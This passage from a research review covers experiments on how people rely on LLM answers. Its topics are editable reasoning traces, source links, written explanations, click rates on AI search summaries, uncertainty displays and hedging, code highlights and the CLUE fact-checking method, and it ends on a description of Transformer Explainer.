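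*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides a trace into steps that users can check one at a time. Clicking a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. If a user corrects a step, the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest. In the bathroom example, a user could correct the conversion in step 3 without losing the first two steps. Participants found this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, but those are opinions, like the ratings of Hippo.

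In *Vis-CoT* (Pather, 2025), users removed faulty branches from a graph of the reasoning and added their own premises. The paper reports that final answers were up to 24 percentage points more accurate than with systems that did not allow this. Part of such a gain must come from what the users already knew. Someone who can't tell that a branch is faulty has no reason to remove it, and could make a correct answer wrong by removing a sound one.

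Editing can also introduce new errors. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) reports that, in tests, a fact-checking tool misinterpreted one participant's feedback and changed the trace incorrectly, and the reasoning was then difficult to correct. Another participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the tool was revising the existing trace, not writing a new reply.

People who have worked on a trace may also check the final answer less carefully. Pang and colleagues found that seven participants felt more cautious about the answer with Hippo and seven felt less cautious. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer because it would reflect their own feedback. That reason makes sense for a question about how to deal with a difficult friend, but it could lead someone whose correction was wrong to trust a wrong answer.

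## Experiments with written reasons, sources and evidence

People who can't solve a problem themselves are unlikely to find an error by reading the model's reasoning, as Palod and colleagues found with exam questions. A source gives them something outside the model to compare the answer with. Several experiments have tested whether written reasons, sources or evidence help people form correct beliefs.

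### Reasons and links for hard factual questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this.

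Some responses contained only the answer. Others added a paragraph of reasons, three links or both. Participants could open the links but could not search the web. They then gave their own answer. In the table, "accepted" means they gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show their ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well the response justified its answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
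|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

With no reasons or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Adding reasons made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding only links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When reasons appeared alongside the links, most of that drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

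Kim and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own answers, not their trust in Theta. Links raised confidence even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Participants also wrote that links made a response more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag".

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. People who ignored the links answered correctly 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. So nearly half of the overall improvement on wrong answers came from people who didn't open anything. The researchers suggest that links may encourage slower thinking. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

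Three of the 12 paragraphs that supported a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent paragraph, 69.7% with a contradictory one and about 73% with none. A visible contradiction therefore seems to cancel the persuasive effect of the reasons, but this is based on only three questions, and people may have doubted those answers anyway.

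The best display depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, 52.6% of people's answers were correct with links alone and 51.5% with reasons and links. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the model were right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. Links alone would lead to more correct answers only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. These estimates are rough, because people might become less suspicious of a more accurate assistant.

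### Search results and arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed participants the source text itself instead of links. Eighty crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons".

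The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, selected by a search program. The third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same ten paragraphs, along with its verdict. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The fourth group saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the third group's explanation.

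The table shows how many claims people judged correctly, divided by whether the one-sided explanation had the right verdict. The claims are divided this way even for the groups that never saw the explanation. A dash marks a time that the paper shows only in a chart.

| Display | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
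| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

Arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but they also made people reject more of ChatGPT's correct verdicts. At the rates in the table, showing both sides produces more correct judgements than a one-sided explanation only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. Showing both sides was also no better than showing the paragraphs alone.

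People who saw arguments for and against a claim mostly chose the one that seemed stronger, which is risky because ChatGPT could invent support for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. The argument for the claim repeated that rank, and the argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth. A reader without a source can't tell which number is made up. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue for the side it was given, so both texts reached the same verdict, and readers took this as a sign that the other side had no good arguments.

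The two-sided display also left out ChatGPT's own verdict. Some of the drop in over-reliance may have come from this omission rather than from the opposing argument. Another group that saw both arguments and the verdict would have separated the two effects. With only 16 people per group, the smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance.

Si and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each judgement, but didn't measure trust either. People who saw the Wikipedia paragraphs were more confident than those who saw only ChatGPT's text, including when they were wrong. The links in Kim and colleagues' study had the same effect.

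### Why one-sided reasons support right and wrong answers alike

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and writes an equally convincing paragraph for every answer. A reader who finds one of these paragraphs convincing should still think the answer has an 80% chance of being right. The paragraph is evidence only if paragraphs for right answers look different from those for wrong ones.

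Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. Participants rated the two justifications almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51. The reasons made people more confident but didn't help them tell which answers were right. Many of Si and colleagues' participants said they had followed the explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia paragraphs, or because they knew nothing about the subject.

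*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was instructed to argue either for or against it. The conversations changed average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments.

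A contradiction is useful because it occurs more often with wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' material, a quarter of the paragraphs for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of those for right answers did. At that rate, 5 of the 20 wrong answers in the example would come with a contradiction, and a careful reader could reject all five. Of the other 95 answers, 80 would be right, or 84%, so a consistent paragraph should raise the reader's confidence only from 80% to 84%.

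Some of Si and colleagues' participants caught ChatGPT's errors by noticing that it contradicted itself. When people who saw only the explanation correctly rejected a wrong verdict, 40.7% of their comments mentioned a contradiction. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then stated both facts. A model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer chances to catch its errors this way.

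A source can help because its content doesn't depend on the model's answer. A web page about Brazil gives the same population whether Theta answers yes or no, so it supports the right answer and conflicts with the wrong one. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer when it conflicted with the links. A source helps only if it is real, relevant and accurate, as the links in that study generally were.

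But a model can make more mistakes when its sources are incomplete. ChatGPT's verdict was right 80.4% of the time when Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed, and 67.6% of the time when some was missing. People's accuracy also fell when evidence was missing, so the paragraphs were less useful on the claims where ChatGPT made more mistakes.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments with a chatbot that makes claims about records of events over time and cites the steps of the data analysis behind each claim. When every claim was correct, people tended to rate claims with citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. When the chatbot sometimes made errors, people appeared to rate its incorrect claims as less accurate if they had citations. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with links.

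### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking a source takes time and sometimes helps very little. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding the Wikipedia paragraphs to ChatGPT's explanation increased the time per claim from 1.0 to 2.7 minutes, which adds 170 minutes over 100 claims. At the rates in the table, and with ChatGPT right 78% of the time, people would judge about two more of those claims correctly, and this gain was not statistically significant. Someone checking trivia would do better to read only the explanation and accept the occasional mistake.

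In Kim and colleagues' study, people who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on a question and answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 1.1 minutes and 49.2% for those who didn't. If opening the link caused the improvement, each additional correct answer took about nine extra minutes. That time is easier to justify for a question about a drug dose than for one about whether lungs contain more water than skin.

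Si and colleagues still recommend reading the sources when a mistake would be serious, because average results don't show the cases where the explanation misleads people. They also suggest showing the explanation when the model is probably right and the source text when the model is probably wrong. This would save time, but only if the system can estimate which of its answers are doubtful.

### Evidence next to the answer

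Another way to reduce the effort of checking is to make the evidence easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two boxes on the same screen contained the documents on which the model had based its verdict, and participants could open them with a click. Sun's thesis includes the same study.

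All participants saw the model's certainty as a percentage. One group saw only this percentage, a second also saw written reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the certainty score, such as a conflict between the two documents. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
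|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty score | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 64% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used right or wrong verdicts, or how much they trusted the system. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information, and all but three opened at least one document.

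Warren and colleagues conclude that written reasons need not cause over-reliance when people can easily reach the evidence. That is plausible, since people could compare the reasons with the documents, and some said they had spotted errors in the model's logic this way. But every group had the evidence, so the study can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance. The 36% figure for wrong verdicts is also much lower than Kim and colleagues' 68% to 83% partly because participants who were in doubt could safely choose to do more research, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick an answer.

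Written reasons made people less likely to open all the documents. This could be efficient, because a good summary saves reading, or it could mean that people accepted the model's account of the evidence without checking it. The first people to try the task had instead read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict.

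People who trusted the system more followed its verdicts more often (r = 0.43) and said they used the evidence less (r = −0.29). The paper also reports that trust and following the verdicts were negatively correlated within each of the three groups. The groups hardly differed in either measure, so these negative correlations can't be reconciled with the positive overall one, and one set of figures is probably wrong. The link between low trust and using the evidence is more believable, since some participants wrote that they had checked because they didn't trust the system.

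Participants complained because the documents didn't show where they came from. Some judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, so a false document with plenty of numbers might have persuaded them.

### Source links in everyday use

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports what 900 US adults did on Google in March 2025 during their ordinary web use, rather than in an experiment where people know their task is to judge answers. They had agreed to let an app record the pages they visited. About 18% of their 68,879 searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's language model writes above the ordinary results, usually with three or more sources.

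People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to Google results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without, and ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. The two groups of searches aren't directly comparable because summaries appear more often for longer searches and questions. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for these differences and for individual habits in the same data. People were still less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session when there was a summary, but the researchers caution that they can't establish the cause.

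In a later field experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on an average of 0.61 unpaid results when it was hidden and 0.38 when they could see it, a reduction of 38%. The researchers give a revised estimate of 39.8% in ProMarket. Hiding the overviews had no effect on how easily people felt they could find information or how good they thought the results were.

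Chatbot users seem to behave in much the same way. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots. All nine placed references inside the text, and some repeated them in a sidebar or at the end. Although the researchers asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate, they didn't mention the references, and the students seldom clicked on them. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

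| Study | Where the sources were | How often people opened them |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | In boxes on the same screen | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |
| Kim and colleagues | Links below the answer | At least one link for 26% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | References in nine chatbots | A click rate of about 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| Pew Research Center | Links in Google's AI summaries | One of the first three links in 1% of visits |

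These measures differ too much to compare exactly, but the range is very wide. Easy access probably explains part of the difference. People also have less reason to check when they look up a film's release date than when a researcher asks them whether a claim is true.

### Citations that nobody opens

Even if people rarely open sources, they may take citations as a sign of quality. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where users asked their own questions, received answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

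Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. They estimated how the votes related to the number of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so in either case an increase of one unit on the standardised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57% in their statistical model. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

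This suggests, but doesn't prove, that voters counted citations without checking them. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, such as covering more of the question. Miroyan and colleagues also found that answers citing Wikipedia did worse, perhaps because its articles are long and less suitable for current events. So voters seemed to care which sites an answer cited, even if they didn't check what the pages said.

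How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Overall, the relation between citing and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a relation.

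Citations can be missing where users most need them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. It found that 327 of the overviews cited no source, and that overviews were less likely to cite one when the question was longer, more complex or riskier. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that passages with citations typically made up 39% of Gemini's product recommendations. The rest may have been accurate, but users had no link to check it with.

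A list of citations also leaves out most of what the system found. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT in real conversations cited about four pages per response and cited only 13.3% of the pages its searches returned. The uncited pages may have been irrelevant or repetitive, but a user who opens every link can't tell whether any of the uncited pages contradicted the answer.

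### What logs and experiments can measure

Browsing logs record what people do when they ask their own questions and nobody has asked them to check the answers. A laboratory study would probably not have predicted the 1% click rate in Pew Research Center's data. But a log doesn't show whether the answer was right, what the person believed afterwards or why they didn't click on the sources. They may have been misled, recognised the answer as correct, or not cared much either way.

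In an experiment, researchers know the correct answers and can assign displays at random, so they can measure over-reliance directly. However, they also pay participants to be attentive, and they affect how much a source helps by choosing the questions, checking the sources and making about half the answers wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly about 13 percentage points more often if they opened a link. They opened one for a quarter of the wrong answers, which works out to about three more errors caught per 100. If people opened sources only 1% of the time, as in the Google data, and each click helped just as much, they would catch roughly one more error per 800 wrong answers. They could catch more if they click mainly when they are suspicious, or fewer if the sources are worse than the ones the researchers chose.

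Agarwal and Sen's browser extension comes closest to filling this gap, because it randomly changed the display during people's ordinary searches. But it measured clicks and satisfaction, not whether people had learned anything false. The same design could measure this if the extension occasionally asked users a factual question about something they had just looked up, and researchers compared the answers of users who had and had not seen a summary.

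## Experiments with displays of uncertainty

Users can check an answer by opening its source, but they rarely do. An uncertainty display, such as a percentage next to the answer, could show them which answers are worth checking.

### Where the number comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three sources for a numerical measure of a model's uncertainty: token probabilities, repeated answers and the model's own statement.

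A language model calculates a probability for each token, so if "Canberra" has a probability of 0.90, the interface can show 90%. In longer answers, however, the probabilities also depend on wording. A model might be equally likely to begin with "Canberra" or "The capital" without any uncertainty about the city. One alternative is to ask the model whether its finished answer is true or false, and use the probability of "true".

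A program can also send a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are Canberra and two are Sydney, the score is 80%. This takes ten runs, and the program has to count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer. A wrong answer can also get a high score, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The easiest method is to prompt the model for a confidence estimate. This estimate is generated text, like a self-explanation, and it tends to be too high.

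### Calibration

A model's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If ten answers are marked "80% sure" and eight are right, the score is calibrated. If only five are right, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. To measure calibration, researchers group answers with similar scores and average the gaps between each group's score and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

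Even a calibrated display may not help users decide what to check. Suppose eight of ten answers are right. A display that marks all ten "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint which two are wrong. Another display marks six answers "100% sure", all of them right, and four "50% sure", two of them right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and a user who checks only the four answers marked "50% sure" will find both errors.

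Researchers measure this difference with the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If ties count as half, the display that marks everything 80% has an AUC of 0.5 and the other has an AUC of 0.875. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that models' scores mostly have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

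Warnings with a score in that range can still save users work. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a warning appears on 14 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.75. A user who checks the 30 marked answers will find 14 errors, compared with about six from checking 30 at random, but will miss the six wrong answers that have no warning. The same paper notes that reducing errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers could mean discarding more than half of the valid ones. A warning does less harm because the user still sees the answer.

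### Model confidence and users' belief

Without such a score, users have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, but not the model's own score, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

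| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's score | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC, and they overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate, because the researchers included many on which the models had low scores, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. That choice can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on how often a model is right.

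Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed long explanations more than short ones, and believed the briefest version least. Yet the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: the AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version. A developer could therefore increase users' confidence in a chatbot by making its explanations longer.

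The stated confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") also strongly affected belief, although it was unrelated to the model's actual score. To estimate the effect of linking the two, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the judgements where the stated confidence happened to match the score. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUC.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and a warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overrode the model, which was right on 39% of those questions.

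### Hedges in words

Warnings may be more useful to people who can look up the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, which preceded their study with Theta, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource. Of these workers, 290 also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as a fictional search assistant's. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

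One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half the answers. Another saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

| Group | Same answer as the assistant | Correct answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
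| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the assistant significantly less and gave significantly more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Agreement with an answer also fell more when it was introduced by an impersonal hedge (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than by a first-person one (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

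People without the assistant did best, but only because the assistant was wrong so often. When it didn't hedge, the assistant raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% if it was right and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% if it was wrong. At these rates, people would benefit from the assistant if it were right more than about 75% of the time.

*U-Lens* (2026) suggests that users may find worded uncertainty intuitive because it resembles ordinary conversation. But small changes in wording can affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those beginning with "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although many people would use these two phrases interchangeably.

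### Highlights on code

A hedge about a whole answer doesn't show which word may be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlights could help 30 programmers find errors in code. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. One program had no highlights, and another had the lowest-probability tokens highlighted.

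In the third, the highlights marked tokens that a programmer would probably need to change. To predict these edits, the researchers asked six other programmers to correct each program, then highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests the corrected program passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
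| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

One program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The predicted edits highlighted only that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A low probability often means only that the code could continue in several good ways, for example because a new variable can have almost any name.

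Programmers were significantly faster with predicted edits than with probability highlights, which had no benefit over plain code. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The predicted edits were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had corrected the same programs. The experiment suggests that programmers can use an accurate signal, but a developer would still need a way to produce one for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose learning such a signal from records of programmers' edits.

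The participants preferred shading to exact probabilities. Like the engineers in the earlier workshops, they also wanted to know why the model was uncertain.

### Words, numbers and colour compared

Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays of uncertainty with 192 people who had a degree but no medical job. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which answered half of them correctly. Participants could open links or search the web. One group saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, another saw a graph with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the least certain words shaded red. A dash marks a figure that the paper shows only in a chart.

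| Display | Same answer as the model | Correct answers | Opened a link | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 4.25 |
| Single bar | 65.7% | 61.7% | – | 4.09 |
| Graph of steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 3.96 |
| Red words | 73.0% | 64.8% | – | 4.16 |

No display made people's answers more accurate. The red shading significantly increased agreement with the model, although a warning should reduce agreement when the model is wrong. Perhaps people read the unshaded words as verified. The graph made people less sure of their own answers but also less likely to open links or search the web. One participant who saw the graph said the tool already summarised "all key information".

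The displays differed in the source of their numbers as well as their level of detail. The red words used token probabilities, while the bar and the graph used the model's own statements. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the numbers' quality.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine and rated its accuracy and how much they would trust the chatbot. Some saw a high- or low-confidence label, either below the answer or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw none of these.

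The displays had small effects on people's first impressions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever display they saw. Because participants rated a single answer and didn't have to act on it, the experiment can't show whether any display reduces over-reliance.

The researchers' interviews with eight users suggest why a percentage may not work as intended. Some users read it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, and the medical specialists in Carvallo and colleagues' study also rated a displayed probability highly. In a survey of 1,000 users, one of the least common ways to check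 an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was.

### When the signal is wrong

A badly calibrated display could be worse than none, because a user who sees "95% sure" on a wrong answer may decide not to check it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o confidently answering that "strawberry" contains two Rs. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so users didn't need to verify it again.

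But removing the display doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary explanations already make people too confident. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random in their experiment, yet the group that saw first-person hedges answered more accurately, which suggests that even an uninformative warning can help. A first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the assistant was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the assistant was right. Some participants said the hedges prompted them to open the links or search the web.

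This benefit depends on how often the assistant is wrong. At the same rates, adding first-person hedges at random would do more harm than good if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy by almost 12 points when the assistant was right, the threshold is about 57%. These figures are rough, but they mean that warnings on a mostly accurate model help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

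Models may not be good at deciding where to put such warnings themselves. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages about moves in a puzzle and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that each piece had gone in the right place. With generic messages, they rated right and wrong moves almost equally. When the messages described the move, they rated right moves 16.8 points higher than wrong ones, and adding hedges increased this gap to 27.7 points. In an exploratory group that saw messages the model had hedged itself, the gap was only 8.8 points.

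A more cautious design would show doubt but never confidence. Kim and colleagues advise against first-person statements of confidence, which could increase over-reliance. Users might still treat every answer without a hedge as safe, but there was no sign of this in their experiment. When the assistant was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for people who had seen impersonal hedges and 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge.

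### Naming the conflicting evidence

Suppose a model checks the claim that a supplement shortens colds, using one passage that reports a benefit and another that finds none. "55% certain" tells the user that there is doubt, but not what to read. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that names the conflict. It has four steps:

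1. The program takes the model's probabilities for three verdicts (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral) and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 0.11.
2. It selects the last-layer attention head that matters most to the verdict. From that head's weights, it finds pairs of phrases that are strongly connected across the claim and the two passages.
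3. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The first model receives the three strongest pairs, states its verdict and explains how they affect its certainty.

In a second version, the program also reduces the attention to all other words while the model writes the explanation.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts. A faithful explanation should mention an inserted word more often if the word changed the model's uncertainty. When they asked a model to find the conflicts itself, the correlation between mentions and changes in uncertainty was between −0.03 and −0.13, so the explanations tended to mention the wrong words. The second version of CLUE improved the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still very weak. One reason for the weak correlation may be the choice of attention head,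 since highlights from the most influential last-layer head were also among the least informative in the tests with Newport County.

Twelve people then ranked explanations for 40 claims. For each claim, they saw three explanations, one from each of the two versions of CLUE and one from the simple request. The paper reports that a CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. But random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time, because two of the three came from CLUE.

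The differences in average rank were small. For overall quality, the two versions of CLUE averaged 1.91 and 1.93, and the simple request averaged 1.97, where 1 is best. The raters also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on helpfulness was never above 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study therefore provides little evidence that people prefer CLUE, and it didn't compare CLUE with percentages or hedges.

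In the earlier fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd workers, giving people reasons for the model's uncertainty, rather than a percentage alone, did not significantly change how often they used wrong verdicts. But Sun and colleagues note that people judged the reasons more helpful.

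## Trials of tools that show lay users the model's internals

CLUE shows users only the explanation built from its attention weights, not the weights themselves. Other researchers have shown lay users a model's internals and tried to make them accessible by adding a lesson, letting users change the calculation, or translating the numbers into words.

A trial of such a tool can measure whether people learn how language models work (for example, that a model writes one token at a time) or whether they get better at judging a particular answer. Someone who knows a lot about tokens may still have to look up whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, which requires no knowledge of tokens. None of the trials of the tools below asked people to tell right answers from wrong ones.

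### Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in the user's web browser. The user types a sentence and watches coloured bands trace the tokens through the model to a list of possible next tokens and their probabilities. The screen shows one layer and one attention head at a time, with the other heads stacked behind it. Clicking on the attention step starts an animation of how the head turns queries and keys into weights, which appear as a grid in shades of purple. Users can also change how random the choice of the next token is, and beginners can follow a step-by-step guide on a text card.

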